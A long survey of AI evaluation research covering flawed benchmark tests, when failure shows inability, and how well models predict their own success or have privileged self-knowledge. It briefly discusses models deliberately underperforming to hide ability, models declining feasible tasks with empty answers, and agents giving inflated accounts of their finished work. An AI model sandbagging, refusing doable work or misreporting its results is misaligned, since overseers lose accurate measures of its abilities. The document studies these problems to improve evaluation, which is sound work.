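Some models passed flawed items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so the model had probably learned about it from public release notes. On an item like this, a model may fail because it hasn't seen the answer, even if it is better at programming than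 a model that passes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have overly strict tests, or descriptions that are misleading or leave out requirements. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Auditors therefore need to examine successes as well as failures, because checking only failures would mostly uncover reasons to raise a model's score.

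Sometimes a model fails a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, even though the scoring works as intended. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a paper by Baidu researchers, describes a model whose score on BBH, a test of reasoning, fell by almost half to 25.14 after further training. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When they restored that signal and used the same training data, the model scored 66.44, higher than before the further training.

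### No real attempt

*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on spatial problems. One task was to find a Delaunay triangulation, which joins a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. In one case, a model treated the problem as computationally infeasible and returned an empty list. The checking program marked this as a failure, but it had no triangles to check. The failure came entirely from the model's own claim that the task was infeasible.

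That claim was probably wrong about the task and right about the model. Delaunay triangulation is a standard calculation that ready-made software can do. When the models could run code, their accuracy on these problems rose by 36 to 56 percentage points, to between 40% and 64%. Without tools, their accuracy was only 4% to 16%, so a model that expected to fail would usually have been correct.

Vira and Harris asked another language model to sort the failures and low scores into five types. In one type, the model being tested declined the task or returned an empty or placeholder answer. This type made up 68% of GPT-5.2's failures without tools and 44% with them, while its share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures tripled with tools. These figures are rough because the sorting model had to choose a single type for each failure. They also told it to include triangulation answers with no readable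 list of triangles in this type, and some of those may have been real attempts.

Harding and Sharadin would discard an empty answer and look for conditions in which the model tries. This seems right when a model refuses because of its training, or gives up on a problem it could have solved. But a model may also return nothing because it can't work out how to begin, and then the empty answer is evidence of inability. One way to distinguish these cases is to give the model a smaller version of the problem, or require some answer, and see whether it produces anything sensible.

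Models can also underperform on purpose, and further training on the task may recover the ability. But training can also teach a model something new, so success afterwards does not prove that the model could do the task before.

### When failure does show inability

Repeated failure becomes strong evidence of inability once further improvements to the test conditions stop helping. Vira and Harris varied the number of tokens that two of the models they tested could produce on the most basic group of problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4% with 1,024 tokens to 76% with 32,768, but was 73% with 65,536. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 12% to 55% and stayed there. Both models would have seemed almost incapable of spatial reasoning if they had been tested only with the smallest limit. A shortage of tokens doesn't explain most of the failures that remained at the largest limit, though a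 lack of tools or a poor prompt still might.

The number of attempts matters too. All three models scored zero, with and without tools, on a task that involved levelling terrain with explosives. But the task had only nine problems, and each model tried each problem once per set-up. The Baidu researchers had a stronger case, because their model, before its extra training, had failed every 2026 competition problem in all 128 attempts. That leaves open a success rate of only up to about 2.3% on any one problem, so more attempts with the same prompt probably would not have helped much.

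It also helps to know that the test can be passed. GPT-6 Astra resolved Erdős problem 74 in six attempts out of six, so the other models' failures can't be due to an undecidable statement or a checker that rejects every proof. A tester who has no such example can try an easier version of the task. If the model fails that too, she should check the test for faults before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

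Some inabilities can be proved without any trials. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the principle that a system's reply can depend on an input only through what the system registers of it. Let P(*s*) be what the system registers of input *s*, and let E be the rule that turns this into a reply. The argument is short:

1. Suppose two inputs *s* and *t* look the same to the system, so P(*s*) = P(*t*).
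2. Then E(P(*s*)) = E(P(*t*)), which means that the system gives both the same reply.
3. If no reply is correct for both, the system must get at least one of them wrong.

If software passes only the first 20 characters of each question to a model, the model never receives the last seven digits of "123456789012 × 987654321098". It receives the same input for ten million different questions, each with a different product, so any given reply can be correct for at most one of them. Random choices in generating the text don't help, because each set of random choices still produces the same reply to all the questions. No prompt that includes only those 20 characters of the question would enable the system to multiply such numbers reliably.

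The proof applies to the system as assembled. If an engineer removes the 20-character limit, the same model may multiply correctly. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness imposed a milder limit of this kind by dropping old messages. If two games differed only in the dropped messages, and the model had kept no record of them, it could not respond to the difference.

A system must register a distinction to perform a task that depends on it, but registering it is not enough. A program that copies its input back to the user gives a different reply to every multiplication problem, yet it can't multiply.

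The proof in the example depends on knowing how the software cuts the question, and a tester couldn't have been as certain from watching the system's replies. Mahran argues that behavioural tests can set only a lower bound on what a system can distinguish. A system that responds appropriately to a difference must register it, but one that gives the same reply in both cases may be unable to tell them apart, or may register the difference and not show it. Mahran concludes that we can't establish from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability unless we assume it is cooperating.

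This result concerns the worst case, a system that can follow any rule, however complicated, for turning what it registers into replies. Real models may not be able to do that. But the result still shows why proving inability requires information about how the system works. This information is much easier to get from the software around a model, which might limit the length of its output, than from the model's parameters.

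### "It could under better conditions"

After any failed test, someone can say that the model would have succeeded under better conditions. If this means only that it would succeed under at least one possible set of conditions, no finite number of failures can refute the claim, but that doesn't make it reasonable to believe.

How far a failed search should lower our confidence depends on how likely the search was to find the ability if it was there. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. She runs a thorough programme of tests that would reveal it 80% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability is

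(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

A second programme that is just as thorough and fails independently would reduce this to about 4%. A quick test that would have revealed the ability only 10% of the time would leave the estimate at 47%. Three people's failures with the same poor harness are not independent, because the same fault could have caused them all.

The 80% figure is hard to know. An evaluator can roughly estimate it by applying the same procedure to models that have succeeded at the task elsewhere and counting how often the procedure detects the ability. The estimate will be less reliable for a new model that needs a different kind of prompt or harness. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer she needs to be before anyone acts on a negative result. Missing an ability to attack computer networks would do much more harm than missing an ability to write limericks.

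The conditions also need limits, since a prompt that contains the answer would make almost any model look capable. People who disagree about what a model "could" do may have different limits in mind, as when one is thinking of the model alone and the other of the product with all its tools.

When people say a model "cannot" solve a problem, they usually mean that its success rate is below some threshold. A tester can check a claim such as "with these tools and up to $300 per attempt, this model solves this problem less than 1% of the time". About 300 straight failures would support it at the 95% level, and a few early successes would be strong evidence against it. A critic who still thinks the model could do better can name a different harness or a larger budget to test. OpenAI did this for ARC-AGI-3 when it named two settings, changed them and published the new score. Unless critics name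 such conditions, they have given no reason to expect a different result.

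## How well AI systems predict their own success

Since late 2025, several research groups have compared the self-reports of language models and agents with how well the systems performed. Nearly all the systems they tested overestimated how often they would succeed, but many of the reports still gave some information about which tasks would go well.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose a system estimates its chance of success on each of 100 tasks before attempting them. It says 90% for every task it then solves and 80% for every task it fails, and it solves half of them. Its average prediction is 85%, so

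Overconfidence = average predicted success rate − actual success rate = 85% − 50% = 35 points

These predictions are much too high, but the system gave every task it solved a higher prediction than any task it failed, so their AUROC is 1, the highest possible. Anyone who knows the system's record can interpret a prediction of 90% as a sign that it will solve the task and 80% as a sign that it will fail.

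A second system predicts a 50% chance of success on every task and also solves half of them. It isn't overconfident, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a solved and an unsolved task is a tie, which counts as half. Its predictions therefore don't help in choosing between tasks.

Researchers also use the Brier score, for which lower values are better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

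| Predictions | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for solved tasks, 80% for failed ones | 35 points | 1 | 0.325 |
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The first set after correction | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the uninformative predictions above the informative ones until someone corrects the informative ones for overconfidence, so overconfidence and discrimination are worth assessing separately. An outsider with enough past results can correct overconfidence, but that correction cannot distinguish between two tasks that received the same prediction.

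### Predictions before an attempt

The most detailed study is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut. Its first experiment used 1,140 programming tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families were all overconfident, despite a warning in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

More capable models did not generally predict their own success better. Only the Claude family showed a trend. As general capability increased, its models' overconfidence fell steadily and their AUROC tended to rise, but most of them had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

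A single attempt is a noisy check on a prediction. If a model gives itself a 50% chance and fails, the prediction may still have been right. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, dealt with this by letting each model attempt each task up to 32 times. The tasks involved working through a computer's command line, for example to repair software or process data. Beforehand, each model saw only the description of the task and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. All three were overconfident:

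| Model | Overconfidence on the easier benchmark | Overconfidence on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

Models that predict the same chance of success can perform very differently. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its predictions were sometimes low for tasks that were too hard for it.

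A model's actions can also predict whether it will succeed. *Search2Skill* (2026) describes four models that could either answer a science question directly or first search for missing knowledge. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they later got wrong than on those they got right. If we treat the choice to search as a prediction of failure, these differences correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.68. That is clearly better than chance, but a model that relied on this signal would still often search when it knew the answer and often fail to search when it didn't.

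### Nine contracts at a dollar each

A model that can predict its failures should be able to avoid costly ones. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of programming contracts. A model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and neither gained nor lost if it declined. All its earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so it could learn from them.

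The researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They built a sequence of nine contracts for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Half of all the contracts were therefore solvable. (For two models released later, the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit this pattern.) The average profit per contract was

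½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts every contract, declines every contract or chooses at random makes nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. To make money, a model has to discriminate between tasks and set the right threshold for accepting them. The system that gives 90% for tasks it completes and 80% for tasks it fails would earn nothing with a threshold of 50%, because it would accept every contract, but would earn the maximum with a threshold of 85%.

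By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts and its profits had risen, although it was no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at and its stated chances of success had fallen only slightly. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 benefited most from experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general capability did not guarantee better learning. Even after repeated failures, no model's average predicted chance of success fell as low as 50%.

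Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions matched their stated chances of success. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its stated chance was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, as someone would who believed the stated chances and disliked risk. This is evidence that the percentages reflected whatever guided the decisions. But the models gave the percentage just before the decision, in the same reply, so stating the number may have changed the decision. The contracts may also have been easier to tell apart than most real work, because each task was solved by all the models or by none.

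Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to hide its ability by deliberately scoring low on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but expects to solve 90. To score 45, it tries on half of those 90 and fails the rest on purpose, so it solves only about 30. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for testers to notice.

### Predictions during and after the work

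A system's estimates might improve as it works, since it learns more about the task. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving one out for technical reasons. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per problem. After each use, it had to estimate its chance of eventually solving the problem.

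Most models' estimates did not improve much as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident about the problems they would solve, but their confidence about the problems they would fail slowly caught up. Several of them discriminated much better again when asked to reflect on their submitted answers.

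Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned before replying did no better overall than those that didn't, which surprised the researchers. This result suggests that the lack of reasoning was not the main cause of the overconfidence in the first two experiments.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in three newer models. They used 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated whether the first would succeed. These estimates are self-reports in a loose sense, because one copy of the model reports on another. The second agent made its estimate before the work began,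 at three points during it, or after reading the finished code. It could read files but couldn't run the code.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before | Three quarters through | Estimate after | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

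The paper reports that Gemini, after finishing its work, estimated a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Its predictions before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

All three models became less confident partway through, but confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was not much use as a warning. Reading the finished code did not improve their predictions either. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the work, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but code that looks reasonable may also reassure an agent that would otherwise think about what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not be possible to find the exact name of a browser setting.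 After reading the finished code, which was tidy but failed, an agent gave 82%.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, overconfidence fell in all three models. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for code that worked (11 points) and code that didn't (12 points), so subtracting a fixed amount would have had the same benefit. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working code and 16 for faulty code, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The search may therefore have helped these two models tell which code was faulty, although neither difference was statistically significant.

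Some agents also overrate finished work when they give it a score instead of a probability. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, report an early study in which agents rebuilt a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that they could run but not read. The agents then scored their work out of 100, and the researchers compared each score with the percentage of hidden tests the program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and their scores had little relation to the test results. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes scored its work in the mid-90s when the program passed fewer than half the tests.

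### Systems that underestimate themselves

In the same study, Claude Opus 5 made the opposite error and usually scored its own work too low, typically by more than 10 points. It twice gave itself 86 when its programs passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

This may reflect a tendency to avoid extreme scores more than self-knowledge. Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so it had little room to overrate its work. A model that gave every program 86 would underrate most of them and greatly overrate the few that failed. When Opus 5 tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, it gave itself about 70, although its program passed less than 15% of the tests.

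Claude Opus 4.5 also underestimated itself partway through the tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. When three quarters of the work was done, its average estimate of its chance of success was 10 percentage points below its actual success rate, but after the work it was 34 points above. Across all their models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

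Agents may also underestimate how fast they can work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them and then let them work without a time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were too long for 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. Sol's estimates were typically about three times too long. An agent relying on such an estimate could turn down a job it had ample time to finish.

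Underestimates are harder to notice in ordinary use because users see when a model accepts a task and fails, but usually nobody finds out when it declines a task it could have done. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by running every task separately, whatever the model had predicted. A study that scored only the tasks a model agreed to attempt would miss underestimates.

### Faulty tests and unstated conditions

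A model's measured overconfidence depends partly on the test. Suppose a model predicts success on 60% of its tasks and does solve 60%, but the tests wrongly reject a quarter of its correct solutions. Its measured success rate is then 45%, so it seems 15 points overconfident. Its discrimination will also seem worse, because some of its correct predictions of success now count as mistakes.

Faults of this kind affect the benchmarks in these studies. The 82 flawed problems that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could account for up to 16 points of the overconfidence in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment. OpenAI also estimates that 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If the same share of the tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used were broken, and the tests rejected a correct solution to each of them, Gemini's true success rate would be 52%, still 25 points below its estimate of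 77%. Claude's would be 57%, only 4 points below its estimate of 61%. This assumption is extreme, since some of the broken tests are too lenient and many solutions to the broken tasks were probably wrong anyway. Gemini's overconfidence is therefore well established, but the size of Claude's is less certain.

A small technical fault can make an agent look overconfident when it has correctly said that its program works. In the main AgentTime experiments, the software that collected the agents' programs dated every file 1 January 1970. A common Python packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980, so 14 of 47 programs failed to build and scored zero. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko noticed the problem and graded those programs again.

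Predictions can also be wrong because they concern different conditions from the test. In *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B solved 43% of the easier tasks with one harness and 25% with another. The prompt for its prediction mentioned only "a terminal environment" and didn't specify the harness, so the same prediction would have been about 18 percentage points more overconfident with the second one. A prompt for a prediction should describe the tools, limits and scoring as fully as a prompt for the attempt would.

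### Comparison with people

People are often bad at predicting their own success too. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, because having them do the programming tasks would have cost too much. But they cite a study in which Cash and colleagues asked people and language models about trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were usually at least as accurate as people's, and their discrimination was similar to what Barkan and colleagues found for programming. Xu and colleagues found that models' calibration (how closely their stated chances match their results) depends less on task difficulty than people's does.

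These comparisons use questions that take seconds or minutes to answer, so they provide little evidence of how a model's claim that it can finish a long project compares with an experienced engineer's. The engineer can usually draw on her memory of similar projects. The contract experiment gave models a short record of this kind, but only some used it well.

People and agents also seem to make different mistakes about time. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. The three agents in AgentTime mostly overestimated how long theirs would take. Correcting a model's predictions for human biases could therefore make them worse.

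The average person is also a low standard for calibration. Barkan and colleagues note that most people are poorly calibrated but a small minority are quite well calibrated, and they suggest comparing models with this minority.

### Training systems to assess themselves

If overconfidence comes partly from training, different training might reduce it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and the training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. One way to reward honest predictions is to penalise the squared error. If a model really has a chance *p* of success and reports *r*, its expected penalty is

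*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is zero only when the report equals the true chance, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its chance of success. But the second term is zero when *p* is 0, so a model could avoid the penalty altogether by failing every task and predicting that it would fail.

Training a model to report its ability can also change that ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each trained model's reports with its ability after training, and measured how much of its problem-solving ability it had kept. They tested reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of accurate self-assessment and retained ability across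 several families and sizes of model. The improvement also carried over to kinds of question outside the training set. A small model on a user's device could use this self-assessment to decide when to pass a question to a larger one.

*KnowRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, with little outside data, to make a model more consistent about which tasks it judges feasible. This should help if the model's judgements vary at random around the right answer. But a model that wrongly judges a task feasible every time is already consistent, and detecting that mistake requires having the model attempt the task.

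### What a report adds to a known success rate

An observer who knows how often a system succeeds at a kind of task can make a reasonable guess without the system's report, by giving the success rate *p* every time. This strategy has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which we can compare with the scores of the systems' own estimates. For the first three models in the table, the estimates come from whichever of Kaddour and colleagues' methods gave the best score. The other three models made their estimates before attempting the easier tasks in *Blind Spots*.

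| Model | Success rate | Brier score of its estimates | Brier score of always quoting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

In every case, an observer who has tested the system on similar tasks would predict its success more accurately by using its success rate than by taking its reports at face value, though for GLM-5.2 the difference is tiny.

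After correction, their value depends on discrimination. Suppose a system solves 35% of its tasks, and the observer uses its reports only to sort them into a more promising half and a less promising half. The success rate in each half then depends on the AUROC of this sorting:

| AUROC | Success rate in the more promising half | Success rate in the less promising half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35% | 35% |
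| 0.55 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.62 | 46% | 24% |
| 0.80 | 62% | 8% |

An AUROC of 0.62, like that of GPT-5.2-Codex before it starts work, would raise the estimate for a promising task from 35% to 46%. Whether this matters depends on the payoffs. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the observer should decline every task with or without the report, because even 46% is below the 50% she needs to break even. If a success earns $2 and a failure still costs $1, she would make about 5 cents per task offered by accepting everything, and about 19 cents by accepting only the more promising half.

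Reports can also help to choose between several attempts at the same task, where only the order of the estimates matters. Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident model in *Blind Spots*, and in one case it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one was. Yet when it picked the best of 32 attempts at each of the easier tasks, its choice was correct for 54% of them, compared with 42% for an attempt picked at random. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have raised this to 85%.

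A correction is most useful if it also works on tasks that the observer hasn't tested. In *Blind Spots*, subtracting each model's overconfidence on the easier benchmark from its average prediction on the harder one would have given an estimate within 2 or 3 points of its actual success rate. But both benchmarks consisted of command-line tasks, and this correction estimates only the average success rate. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at the task for which it predicted 88%, and subtracting 38 points would still have left an estimate of 50%.

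## Whether a system knows more about its abilities than an outsider

When you say you're hungry, other people usually take your word for it, because you can tell that you're hungry without observing your own behavior. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing your own states that no one else could use. If a language model had privileged access to its abilities, its claim that it can multiply two numbers would deserve some of the same trust. But if a second model, given the same public facts, predicts the first model's success just as well, the first model's report is an informed guess with no more authority than the second model's prediction.

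### How to test for privileged access

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, without being told the setting. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues tested whether this was introspection by showing the prompt and the sentence to other models and asking them the same question. The model that wrote the sentence had no advantage, since any reader can take a wild sentence as a sign of high temperature.

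The basic test gives a model and an outsider the same information and asks both to predict how well the model will perform. Another version asks the model both "How often would you get this right?" and "How often would a capable AI system get this right?" If the answers to the second question are equally accurate for the model, asking it about itself has added nothing.

Comparing a model's accuracy about its own abilities with an outsider's can't settle whether the model draws on its internal states. If the two are equally accurate, the model might still be consulting its internal states and reaching the same answer that the outsider infers from public facts, although an observer would gain nothing by asking the model instead of the outsider. If the model is more accurate, it might only be better at prediction in general.

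### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues used this procedure:

1. They trained a model, such as Llama 70B, to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations.
2. They recorded how the trained model behaved, since the training might have changed it.
3. They trained a different model, such as GPT-4o, on that record.
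4. They asked both models to predict the first model's behaviour.

Binder and colleagues found that each model predicted its own behavior better than the other models did. They also swapped the roles within pairs of models. If Llama is better at predicting Llama and GPT-4o is better at predicting GPT-4o, one model's greater general ability can't explain both results.

Similarity might explain why a model predicts itself better than other models do. Song and colleagues argued that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and every model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this similarity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do. He attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned, but doesn't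 think it shows that models are aware of how they process information.

This dispute may not matter much to an observer who only wants a good prediction, because no available predictor is more similar to the model than the model itself. But if similarity is the whole explanation, a near copy should predict the model almost as well. The model's advantage in predicting itself may also be narrow. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was often limited to simple settings and didn't consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

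### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested a broader kind of self-knowledge. They used nine evaluations. Eight measured behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and giving in to a user who is wrong, and one measured knowledge of 57 academic subjects. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different subjects, and they measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. They then asked the models to predict these rates.

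The predictions were scored by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if there is no such relation. A model that predicts the same rate in every case scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user insisted on a wrong one. It sometimes did, and its constant prediction did not indicate when.

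| Source of the prediction | Average over all evaluations | Knowledge questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Same model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Model about itself, shown the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Same model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
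| Average of other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Showing a model the exact questions helped a good deal, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the general question is better. Comparing the self-reports with the +0.35 for other models' answers is slightly unfair to the self-reports, because averaging the other models' answers removes some of their random error. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02.

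Models did no better when they could consult their past results. A model given its own measured rates in some conditions predicted the rates in the others with a correlation of +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same record, achieved +0.28. Larger models weren't clearly better at predicting their own results either, although the data don't rule out a modest improvement.

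Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change their predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On the knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Someone who asks a model about its own competence may therefore get a more flattering but no more accurate answer than someone who asks about AI systems in general.

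Of the nine evaluations, the knowledge questions come closest to testing ability, but they are poorly suited to detecting privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's scores across subjects was specific to that model. The models mostly did worse on the same subjects, so each had little to know about itself that did not also apply to the others. Their negative result is more informative for behaviour such as breaking a company's rules, where the models differed much more.

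### Training a model to describe its behaviour

Even if models have little self-knowledge by default, training might give them some. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question for a model about its own behaviour. These include how likely it is to answer a problem correctly, whether a change to the prompt would change its answer, and how often its code would use a certain function.

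A model's skill score measures how far its predictions improve on a simple rule that ignores the particular example. If changing the prompt alters a model's answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but has a skill score of zero. Current models scored above zero but made some striking mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623, and both predicted that adding a misleading statement to the prompt would not change their answer. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

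Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these questions improved the overall skill of models from three families. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. Training models to imitate example answers did not reliably help with new kinds of question.

Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how often a change to the prompt would alter an answer. If this training taught a model to consult its own decision process, the model should predict itself better than an equally trained outsider does. The researchers found no consistent advantage in self-prediction, and the Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. They did find an advantage when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B.

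If an outsider predicts a model better than the model predicts itself, that is evidence against privileged access, but the outsider's general skill could hide a real advantage the model has in predicting itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that Qwen scores 60 when predicting itself and 55 when predicting Llama, while Llama scores 45 on Qwen and 50 on itself. Qwen predicts both models better, but its lead shrinks from 15 points on Qwen to 5 on Llama. Llama might then have some special insight into itself that doesn't make up for being a weaker predictor. To detect this, a tester has to compare the size of the leads as well as which model scores higher.

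In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mistakes and other unexpected behaviour in more varied conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because it relied on the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 attempts. Models trained on such experiments became better at predicting the effect of new changes to their prompts. But a careful reader might also suspect that the parameter names were misleading, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the models had learned to introspect.

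### Anticipating an answer

Some experiments have found evidence of self-knowledge in models without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict, without writing out their reasoning, one of the first ten words of their response to a prompt. The best model was correct about 60% of the time. Other tasks included predicting which side the model would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant. But the study compared each model with an average of several others, so a very similar model might have predicted it as well as it predicted itself.

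*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped an outside predictor more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some models may have benefited from access to their private reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without using self-reports. In his Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice question that it answered earlier, but not its earlier answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to anticipate what it would normally answer and avoid it. Because a new prompt alone can change an answer, Ackerman also ran a comparison in which he told models that their answer had been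 lost and asked them to choose again.

Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best only about half as much as perfect self-prediction would require. Some might have been choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. When these models changed an answer, they tended to pick their original second choice. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiment, found that GPT-4o did so for 73% of the answers it changed on factual questions, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining options.

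### What a model would do and what it can do

A model can predict its answer without knowing whether the answer will be right. Suppose it correctly predicts every digit it will give for the product of two 12-digit numbers. To tell whether it can multiply them, it still needs the true product or some other evidence. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar point about their knowledge questions, where a model's score depends on the answer key as well as its responses.

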